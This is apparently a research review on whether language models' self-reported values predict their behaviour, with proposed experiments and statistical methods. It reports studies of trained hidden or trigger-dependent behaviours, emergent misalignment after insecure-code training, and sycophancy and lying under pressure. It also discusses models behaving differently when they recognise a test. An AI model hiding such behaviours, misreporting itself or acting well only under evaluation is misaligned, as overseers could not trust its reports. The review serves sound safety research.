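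Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, but its average of .53 comes mainly from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which all scored above .85. Seven other models scored .15 or below. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-description and behaviour in separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the link fell from .72 to −.14.

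The link between a model's self-description and its behaviour can be stable even when the self-description is wrong. The implicit bias result held when the conversation changed because the behaviour barely changed. Models endorsed unbiased sorting but kept pairing groups with stereotypes, so the tendency is lasting and their descriptions of it are inaccurate.

Giving the models thirty different personas made their answers more consistent between conversations, but did not create a link between answers and behaviour in any model that had lacked one. The models' stated attitudes correlated with their stated intentions at .70 across separate conversations, compared with .49 in people, yet those intentions mostly failed to predict behaviour. A model can evidently reproduce a psychological theory in its answers without behaving in line with it.

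### Steering a model from the inside

A questionnaire and a card game are very different prompts, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its play might only mean that the prompts put it into different states. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by steering the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations, and researchers can add the same direction while the model answers questions and while it gambles.

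The team steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used the card task and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it, along with two questionnaires. It then compared each effect with those of random directions:

- Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities clearly changed self-ratings in 31 of 40 tests, but never changed behaviour in 40 tests.
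- Directions built from the model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-ratings.
- Directions built from instructions to take or avoid risks often changed both. But removing cues such as choosing large quantities left only 32% of the effect on behaviour.

The team combined directions to make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model.

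In the second result, the model's self-description did not change with its behaviour, but the change in behaviour was narrow. A direction built from choices in one game kept just 7% of its effect in the other. It changed, say, how many cards the model turned over rather than its general willingness to take risks, so an accurate answer about risk in general should hardly have changed.

The 7% is a bigger problem for value dimensions than the gap between words and behaviour. If risk-taking in a card game and risk-taking with a balloon depend on different things inside a model, a "risk-taking" factor may not describe any general tendency. However, these results come from small models making single decisions, and the two games might be more closely connected in larger models.

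### Training a behaviour without naming it

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrow set of examples, can change its behaviour more broadly. Betley and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour and then asked the models to describe themselves. In the best-known version, the answer in the examples is always the riskier of two options, or always the safer one. Neither option is labelled as risky or safe, so the model can't learn to call itself risk-seeking by copying the word from them.

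Later teams repeated the experiment with open models. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to take gambles, another to write insecure code, and two to play a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word. They then asked the models direct questions, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code. The answers matched the training 100% of the time for the gambling model, 85% for the coding model, and 66% and 56% for the two word-game models. Adjusting a very small number of parameters in a single layer was enough to produce these results.

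Here the self-description did follow the behaviour. Priming can't explain it, because the training examples weren't in the conversation.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what such training changes inside a model. They found that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices had roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the activations, whatever the text. For the model trained on safe choices, the ten words whose probability the vector raised most included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a concept of caution that the model already had and used for many purposes.

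If the same internal concept of caution drives both a model's choices and its self-description, a stronger concept makes the model more likely to choose the safe option and to produce the word "cautious". The description is then accurate because it shares a cause with the behaviour, not because the model is repeating its training text or observing its own choices. But this also fits the word-meaning reading well, since the shared cause is the concept that the word expresses. The model might call a stranger cautious too, in which case its answer would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

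Wang and colleagues' finding may also explain why steering and fine-tuning gave different results. The fine-tuning examples covered many kinds of choice, and strengthening a general concept may be the easiest way to fit them all. The steering directions came from a single game, where a narrower change would be enough.

Models describe their behaviour much less accurately when it depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The models learned this almost perfectly, but were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger.

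Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied seven behaviours trained into versions of Qwen3 14B, such as switching to French after a rare code word or adding poison to fish recipes. They trained an add-on that keeps the activations associated with a behaviour switched on while the model describes itself. With it, the models gave at least some correct reports of all seven behaviours. An earlier add-on, trained on other models, missed some of the behaviours completely and confidently described others that the models didn't have.

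Kutsyk and Zieliński report that their descriptions reflect what a model has learned rather than just the content of its training data, including harmful tendencies that aren't obvious from the data alone. This is good evidence that the model contains the information. But ordinary questionnaires don't use the add-on, and much of what people want to know about a model's values is conditional, such as whether it stays honest when a user is upset.

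### Harmful models that call themselves harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then reversed this effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to provocative prompts and asked the models whether they were harmful. The table shows averages on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1.

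| Training data | Measure | Original model | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness of replies | .07 | .71 | .43 |
| Trivia | Self-rated harmfulness | near 0 | .62 | .14 |
| Code | Harmfulness of replies | .07 | .39 | .24 |
| Code | Self-rated harmfulness | near 0 | .36 | .23 |

Across the 15 versions, self-rated harmfulness correlated at .79 with harmfulness measured in behaviour, as expected if self-ratings reflect a disposition.

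The trivia result may have a simpler explanation, however. Those models had learned to give wrong answers, so a model that would normally call itself harmless might call itself harmful for the same reason that it names the wrong capital city. Corrective training on right answers would then restore the old self-description, whether or not the rest of its behaviour improved. The figures fit this explanation well, since self-rated harmfulness fell to .14 while measured harmfulness stayed at .43. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models.

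The code models avoid this problem, but they often replied with irrelevant text such as code. On two of the four types of self-rating question, Vaugrante and colleagues scored ambiguous answers as a neutral .5, so confused answers alone would raise the average of a model that started near 0. Vaugrante and colleagues also accept that training may teach models to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

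They also tested something closer to values, using a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, equality, loyalty and authority. The trivia models shifted away from their original positions both on the questionnaire and when asked directly which side of each concern they favoured, but for equality and purity only the direct answers reversed. The code models' two sets of answers sometimes moved in opposite directions. Both measures are self-descriptions, so even perfect agreement between them wouldn't show that the models' moral behaviour had changed.

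### Does a model know itself, or AI assistants in general?

A model could predict its own behaviour fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this with nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They measured how often each model did these things in different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, they recorded how often it abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject. They correlated predicted and actual rates across conditions, separately for each model and evaluation, and averaged the results.

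| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, given only a description | .04 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", shown the questions | .28 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the questions | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself. A model's answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (.25 against .27). The one clear effect of the word "you" was that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

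On some of these tests, self-knowledge could add little to the predictions. Nearly all the models did worst on the same subjects in a test of capability, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. In two tests of tool use, most of the variation was specific to the model, but self-predictions reached only .11 and .22. Those tests involve long interactions, and the model was shown only the start, so even good self-knowledge might not have been enough to predict the behaviour.

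Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. *Looking Inward* (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, and they adjusted their predictions when researchers changed the behaviour.

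The two findings may be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report how it would respond to a single prompt because it computes much of that response while reading the prompt. It doesn't compute at any one moment how often it behaves a certain way across many situations, and a value is much more like that frequency than like a single response.

This also helps explain why models fine-tuned to gamble describe themselves so accurately. Their training pushed them strongly towards one behaviour in every situation, and that behaviour has a simple name. Value dimensions are supposed to summarise the differences between existing models, which are mostly smaller and depend more on the situation. There is little sign that these models' self-descriptions reflect those differences.

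### From one trained behaviour to a value dimension

Even if a model reports a trained behaviour perfectly, that is evidence only about that behaviour, whereas a value dimension such as GPLA's risk-taking factor has to cover many behaviours.

Bozoukov and colleagues' results suggest that self-knowledge is narrower than this. They found almost no similarity between the directions that made models report risk-taking and those that made models report insecure code (cosines between −.27 and .19). This is weak evidence by itself, because Wang and colleagues found that training on the same task twice, from different random starting points, could also produce quite dissimilar directions. Testing whether each set of directions can also produce the other kind of report is more informative. Steering with the risk directions produced correct reports of insecure code only 18–22% of the time, and steering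 with the code directions produced correct reports of risk-taking 10–11% of the time. If both kinds of report reflected a general recklessness, one might have expected the directions to be more interchangeable.

Emergent misalignment, however, suggests that narrow training can change self-description and behaviour together. After training on wrong trivia answers, the largest GPT-4.1 model rated itself as more evil, dishonest, unhelpful, harmful, feared and misaligned, and the trivia models' replies became more harmful across a wide range of topics. If the change in self-ratings is more than a habit of answering wrongly, it is the best evidence here that a broad dimension can link self-description to behaviour. But this would be a single dimension from good to bad, and would not support separate factors for responsibility, rule-following or rationality.

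## Experiments that could separate word meaning from disposition

Word meaning and behaviour usually predict the same pattern of self-ratings, so a correlation between ratings on "fair" and "just" could reflect either. Separating them requires cases where they predict different patterns. Researchers could look for such cases among existing models, create them by training, or invent words defined only by a behaviour. The designs below are proposals; no published study appears to have carried out any of them in full on language models, though several include parts of them.

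### Word pairs on which the readings disagree

In the simplest design, researchers sort pairs of value words by whether the words have similar meanings and whether models that show one of the named behaviours also tend to show the other. They then measure how strongly models' self-ratings on the two words correlate for each kind of pair.

| Meanings | Behaviours | Candidate pair | Word meaning predicts | Dispositions predict |
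|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Go together | Agreeableness, caring about the user | High correlation | High correlation |
| Similar | Don't go together | Agreeableness, cooperation | High correlation | Low correlation |
| Different | Go together | Narcissism, sycophancy | Low correlation | High correlation |
| Different | Don't go together | Utilitarian ethics, self-preservation | Low correlation | Low correlation |

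The candidates come from *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, in which Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 tendencies in three models, one at a time, by prompting or further training, and measured how the others changed. Narcissism and sycophancy tended to rise and fall together, although thinking highly of oneself is quite different from flattering others. Cooperation and agreeableness have similar meanings, but training a model to cooperate made it less agreeable. These are mostly traits rather than values, and the pattern comes from altered versions of three models, so researchers would have to check that it holds across separately trained models.

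The two behaviours in a pair also have to come from separate acts, or the same act will count twice. To guard against this, Hunter and colleagues scored every sample answer for one trait on the scales for all the others, and replaced questions that clearly brought in more than one unintended trait.

Self-presentation could distort the comparison. Narcissism and sycophancy are both undesirable, so models that readily report faults may rate themselves high on both, regardless of how they behave. The traits in the four kinds of pair should therefore be equally desirable on average. A general tendency to give high ratings matters less, since it would raise all four correlations without changing their order.

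Suppose the average correlations, in the order of the table, were .60, .45, .25 and .10. Similar meaning would then add .35 to the correlation on average, and shared behaviour would add .15. Both readings would be partly right, and the design would show how much each contributes.

The 123 value words in GPLA make 7,503 pairs, which should be enough to choose from. Even if similarity in meaning correlated at .71 with co-occurrence in behaviour, about 930 pairs would be above the median in similarity and below it in co-occurrence, and about 930 would be the reverse (assuming both are normally distributed). The two readings differ on these pairs, but many would lie close to the medians, and researchers would want the clearer cases.

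Embeddings would measure similarity poorly here because they handle opposites badly. In the 50 personality statements that Yanitski and Westbury analysed, ordinary and reversed items about the same trait had an average similarity of .58, while items about different traits had .57. People's answers correlated at −.34 for the same-trait pairs and .02 for the different-trait pairs. A researcher who relied on embeddings could therefore put "bold" and "timid" in the wrong cell. Having human judges rate each pair from "opposite" to "same" would avoid this.

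### Weighing meaning against behaviour

Researchers don't have to sort pairs into four boxes. They can use all the pairs at once, with three matrices like those in the dispute over human ratings:

- $R$ holds the correlations between models' self-ratings on each pair of words.
- $S$ holds the similarity in meaning of each pair.
- $B$ holds the correlations between the matching behaviours across models.

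Regressing $R$ on the other two gives each a weight that allows for the overlap between them. If $r_{RS}$ is the correlation between the entries of $R$ and $S$, and so on, the standardised weights are

$$w_S = \frac{r_{RS} - r_{RB}\,r_{SB}}{1 - r_{SB}^2} \qquad\qquad w_B = \frac{r_{RB} - r_{RS}\,r_{SB}}{1 - r_{SB}^2}$$

Human data illustrate this, with ratings from memory in place of self-ratings. In the averages that Romer and Revelle report from Shweder and D'Andrade's review, $r_{RS}$ is .75, $r_{RB}$ is .25 and $r_{SB}$ is .26. The weight on meaning is (.75 − .065)/.932, or about .73, and the weight on behaviour is (.25 − .195)/.932, or about .06. In Romer and Revelle's own experiment, the weights differ greatly depending on how observers recorded the behaviour.

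| How observers recorded behaviour | Weight on meaning | Weight on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier studies, mostly simple counts | .73 | .06 |
| Romer and Revelle, one trait per description | .58 | .22 |
| Romer and Revelle, ratings on all eight traits | −.03 | .93 |

The last two rows describe the same invented men, but the regression attributes the correlations between their traits mostly to word meaning in the first of these rows and entirely to behaviour in the second. The second result is wrong, since the invented men's traits could only have correlated through word meaning. Rating every act on every trait had put word meaning into $B$, so the regression counted it as behaviour.

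Single-choice recording has the opposite fault of hiding real links between similar behaviours. A result is therefore most convincing when it holds under the method biased against it. A large weight on behaviour would be good evidence for dispositions if each behaviour was measured from separate acts. If the researchers had instead rated every act on every value, a large weight on meaning would still be good evidence for word meaning.

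Noise in the behaviour measures also inflates the estimated effect of word meaning. Suppose self-ratings depend only on behaviour, with true correlations of .8 for $r_{RB}$, .6 for $r_{SB}$ and .48 for $r_{RS}$. The correct weights are 0 for meaning and .8 for behaviour. If $B$ has a reliability of .5 because each behaviour is measured on only a few requests, $r_{RB}$ shrinks to .57 and $r_{SB}$ to .42. The weights become .29 for meaning and .44 for behaviour, falsely suggesting that word meaning has an effect. Researchers could build $B$ twice, from two different sets of requests, to estimate its reliability and correct for the noise.

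Existing studies of models have at most two of the three matrices. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, come fairly close. They had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, and compared the ratings with how traits go together in people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The closed models' self-ratings fitted the human pattern well, and the open models' less well. But they did not build a matrix of which behaviours go together across the 22 models, so the match could come from word meaning, accurate self-description, or a good knowledge of fiction. Contreras measured both self-ratings and behaviour in 25 models, but on five dimensions, which make only ten pairs.

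### Why the significance test needs shuffling

Fifty words make 1,225 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each word appears in 49 of them. If models interpret "integrity" so broadly that it correlates with everything, all 49 of its correlations rise together. An ordinary significance test assumes independence, so a correlation of .06 between two matrices would count as significant.

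A permutation test avoids this. Researchers shuffle the words in one matrix, moving each word's row and column together, and recalculate the correlation. After several thousand shuffles, they can see how often randomly matched words produce a correlation at least as large as the real one.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used this test on two matrices covering 385 trait scales, one from people's ratings of fictional characters and the other from a language model's activations. The real correlation was .77, and the shuffled correlations had a standard deviation of .004. An ordinary significance test would have assumed about the same spread, so shuffling made little difference, probably because the direction of each scale was arbitrary and no trait correlated positively with all the rest. Shuffling could matter much more for value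 words, because nearly all of them are favourable and some are much vaguer than others.

Regression needs more careful shuffling, because simply shuffling $S$ also destroys its link with $B$, and the test no longer reflects the overlap between the two. *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions* (Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders, 2007) proposed a method called double semi-partialing, which removes from $S$ whatever $B$ predicts, shuffles what remains, and runs the regression again. In the paper's simulations, this method and an older one, Freedman–Lane, were the most robust of five. All five performed worse when the data were extremely skewed and the predictors had a strong spurious link to the outcome, so a matrix with a few near-synonyms and many unrelated pairs could still make the test unreliable.

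Shuffling words only shows whether a result is likely to hold for other words. Researchers also have to resample the models, keeping related ones together, to find out whether the result would hold for other models.

### Training one behaviour and watching the self-ratings

Researchers could train a model on one behaviour, without naming the behaviour, and see which of its self-ratings change. Unlike comparisons between existing models, this could show whether changing a behaviour causes self-ratings to change.

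One test is to train a model on cooperation and compare its self-ratings before and after. If word meaning drives the ratings, they should rise most for words close to "cooperative", such as "agreeable". If the ratings reflect dispositions, they should follow whatever else changed in the model's behaviour. Hunter and colleagues found that training on cooperation made models less agreeable, less caring towards users, more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests. A model that described itself accurately would report all of these changes, including those that don't fit the meaning of "cooperative".

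Repeating this for many behaviours gives a regression much like the last one. If $A$ is the trained behaviour and $j$ is any other value, the change in the self-rating on $j$ is

$$\Delta R_{Aj} = w_S\,S_{Aj} + w_B\,\Delta B_{Aj} + d_j + e_{Aj}$$

where $\Delta B_{Aj}$ is the change in the behaviour and $e_{Aj}$ is noise. The term $d_j$ is the change that almost any training would produce. It is easy to forget, and it can be large. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the average effect of training on *other* traits predicted how a trait would change at .58. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to care less about the user and claim sentience more often, whatever the target was. It seemed to be drifting back towards the version of itself that existed before its training as an assistant.

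Without $d_j$, this drift could look like self-knowledge. If all training made a model both less caring and less inclined to call itself caring, the two would decline together even if neither affected the other. Training some copies on material chosen to teach nothing in particular would help to estimate the drift. Hunter and colleagues also did this, and the neutral training produced smaller changes in the same general direction.

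Comparing training methods offers an even sharper test. Hunter and colleagues strengthened the same traits either by training on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a judge model scored highly. The side effects of the two methods correlated at only .42. The trained trait has the same name under both methods, so its similarity to every other word is also the same. If self-ratings reflect word meaning, they should therefore change in much the same way after either method, whereas if they reflect dispositions, they should differ in the way the behaviour does.

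These changes would be fairly hard to detect because a typical side effect was only about a quarter the size of the change in the trained trait, and Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. They also didn't ask the trained models to rate themselves on the 24 traits, which is the main addition their experiment would need.

The nearest precedent goes in the other direction, from self-description to behaviour. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. The models then chose among six replies, one for each belief, in each of 96 situations. On kinds of question that the training hadn't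 covered, they chose the reply matching the trained belief about 17% of the time before training and 14–24 percentage points more often afterwards.

Wu and colleagues then controlled for how similar each reply was in meaning to the training text. The effect of the trained belief remained in nine of the ten models. When they described the belief in a prompt instead of training it, the same control reduced the effect from .28 to .02. This exploratory analysis relied on embeddings, with all their problems, but it suggests that similarity in meaning can explain much of a persona prompt's effect on self-description and less of training's effect. Studies that create their respondents with prompts, as GPLA does, may therefore overstate the role of word meaning in trained differences.

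Behaviour also changed. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained to think themselves incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to think themselves capable. But some predictions failed. For example, models with positive beliefs accepted an unfavourable division of money more often than models with negative beliefs.

Training on neutral replies raised choices of the "worthy" answer by 14–24 points in the three models tested, so comparing trained models only with the untrained model would be misleading. When Wu and colleagues used ordinary rating scales, the trained models' ratings only became more positive or more negative overall, without distinguishing worth from competence. The proposed experiment may need to use choices between equally attractive answers to detect finer differences.

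### Invented words

Real value words bring their neighbours with them. A made-up word has none, and researchers can define it by behaviour alone. The experiment might go like this:

1. A model reads several dozen conversations between users and other assistants, some labelled "dorvic" and the rest "melent". The dorvic assistants mention exceptions before they state a rule, and the melent ones state the rule first. Nobody explains this.
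2. The model labels new conversations, to show that it has learned the words.
3. It rates how dorvic and how melent it is itself.
4. In separate conversations, researchers count how often it puts exceptions first.

If self-descriptions reflect dispositions, models that put exceptions first more often should rate themselves as more dorvic. The models can't infer their ratings from the word's meaning. A general idea of how AI assistants behave couldn't explain differences between the models either, because it would lead them all to the same rating. "Melent" is the reversed item, so a model that simply tends to give high ratings will rate itself high on both words.

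To test structure, researchers would teach several such words at once. Some would name behaviours that correlate across models but seem dissimilar, and others would name behaviours that seem similar but don't correlate. This repeats the four-way design with words that have no history of human use.

Models may still translate the new word into an existing one. If the dorvic assistants always asked the user a question first, most models would probably interpret "dorvic" as "curious", and their associations with that word would affect the answers again. Researchers could ask the models for the closest English word and drop any behaviour for which they give the same word. They should also swap the labels in half of the runs, in case "dorvic" sounds unpleasant.

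A positive result would show that models have some information about their own habits, but not that they use it when they rate themselves on "fair" or "wise", where a ready-made answer is available. A negative result would be ambiguous, since a habit like putting exceptions first may be too trivial for a model to have any information about it. A better starting point would be behaviours that matter more but still lack an obvious name, such as deferring to a user on matters of fact but not of taste.

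### How many models it would take

All the comparisons between models need a lot of models. The number needed to detect a correlation of .3, with 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tanh^{-1}(.3)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 85$$

With 25 models, the chance of detecting a true correlation of .3 is about 31%, and the smallest correlation researchers could detect with 80% power is about .54. If unreliable measurement reduces the observed correlation to .65 of its true value, about the average ceiling that Contreras estimated, a true correlation of .3 will appear as roughly .2, and detecting it would take over 200 models.

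The 85 models also have to be independent, and most aren't. Developers release several sizes of one model, and fine-tune new models from old ones. If models come in families of $m$, and members of a family correlate at $\rho_R$ in their self-ratings and $\rho_B$ in their behaviour, the effective number is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_R\,\rho_B}$$

With families of five and both correlations at .7, 85 models provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models from 49 families, which would be equivalent to about 82 independent models, so a study on that scale is possible. But they only gave each model a questionnaire, and measuring dozens of behaviours in each would take far more work.

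Training partly makes up for the shortage of models, because it can produce any number of altered copies of one model. Hunter and colleagues made 240 attempts to change a trait using only three models, but the results describe only those three models. Training a few copies each of 20 unrelated models would probably be a better use of the same budget than training 100 copies of one.

### Keeping word meaning out of the behaviour labels

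The hardest part of all these designs is measuring behaviour without using value words. Researchers often have a language model name the values in conversations, which makes the measurement depend on value words again. The largest study of this kind shows this problem.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values the assistant showed in each one. The most common of the 3,307 distinct values were helpfulness (23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

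This is a much better record of what an assistant does in ordinary use than a questionnaire is. It also shows how much the values an assistant expresses depend on the situation. For instance, "healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

However, its five top-level groups (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values) reflect similarity in meaning, because the team grouped the value names with text embeddings and k-means, as ValueLex did. The groups should therefore not be treated as dimensions of behaviour. The team presents them as a taxonomy and makes no claim about dispositions. The data could also hardly show which values go together across models, since 91% of the conversations came from a single model.

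Counting which labels occur together wouldn't separate word meaning from disposition. In one example from a public collection of chats, a user asks an assistant to shorten the title of an online listing for artificial desserts, and the labelling prompt returns four values: helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. As with GPLA's labels, a single act would raise all four scores.

Labels can also describe the task rather than the model. Huang and colleagues point out that when a user asks for a prayer, the labeller may record "religious devotion" even though the assistant has only written what the user wanted. Their human reviewers approved 98.8% of the value labels in a sample of 80 conversations, but they were judging whether a proposed label was reasonable, which is easier than arriving at the same label independently. More than one label can be reasonable for the same text,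 as all four are for the shortened title.

Telling the labeller to avoid synonyms would remove only part of the overlap. When Geng and colleagues left out pairs of traits that people treat as nearly interchangeable, the match between the model's trait structure and people's impressions fell only from .77 to .71. If other models resemble the one they studied, a labeller has learned both which words mean the same and which traits people expect to find together. It could apply those expectations to a conversation that gives no evidence for them.

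In 1984, Romer and Revelle described an ideal procedure in which each observer would continuously record only one kind of behaviour, without knowing what the other observers recorded. They thought this "perhaps Utopian", because it would take so many people. Using language models as observers would require far fewer. Researchers could run a separate judge for each value, show it only the definition of that value, and give it conversations that no other judge sees. Judges built from the same model would still share that model's biases, so some of the judges should be people. Human judges are especially important when the results will be compared with self-ratings, since judge models may agree with self-ratings for reasons unrelated to how people see the behaviour.

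The safest measures don't involve a judge. Researchers can record how a model divides a sum of money, whether it changes a correct answer under pressure, or how many words it writes. *PersonaManifold* (2026) moves toward such measures by comparing personas through their responses to 150 situations, 48 of them with fixed options, instead of through questionnaires. Fixed options need no labelling, but someone still has to decide which option counts as fair. That decision reintroduces word meaning, but it is made only once for each value, and openly, so other researchers can dispute it.

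### When models recognise the test

A model that can identify what a test measures may adjust its answers to match. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that the embedding of a questionnaire item was closest to the definition of the value or trait it measures 77–81% of the time. A model could therefore produce a coherent factor just by recognising which items belong together. Three Qwen models could barely identify the value or trait when the items instead measured which replies a model is likely to generate (average F1 scores of .06 to .11, where 1 is perfect).

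Recognising a test is a bigger problem when it changes the model's behaviour as well as its self-description. If a model recognises that both a questionnaire and a money game are about fairness, it may call itself fair and then play fairly, though it would do neither reliably in ordinary use. Its answers and behaviour would then correlate even in separate conversations. Separating the conversations, as Kocielnik and colleagues did, therefore removes the influence of earlier answers but not the effect of recognising the test.

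Researchers could measure each behaviour twice, once in an obvious test and once in requests that look like everyday work, such as splitting a bonus between two employees in a spreadsheet. If self-ratings predict behaviour only in the obvious test, they reflect how the model behaves when it detects a test, which would be a kind of disposition, but a much narrower one than "fairness" suggests.
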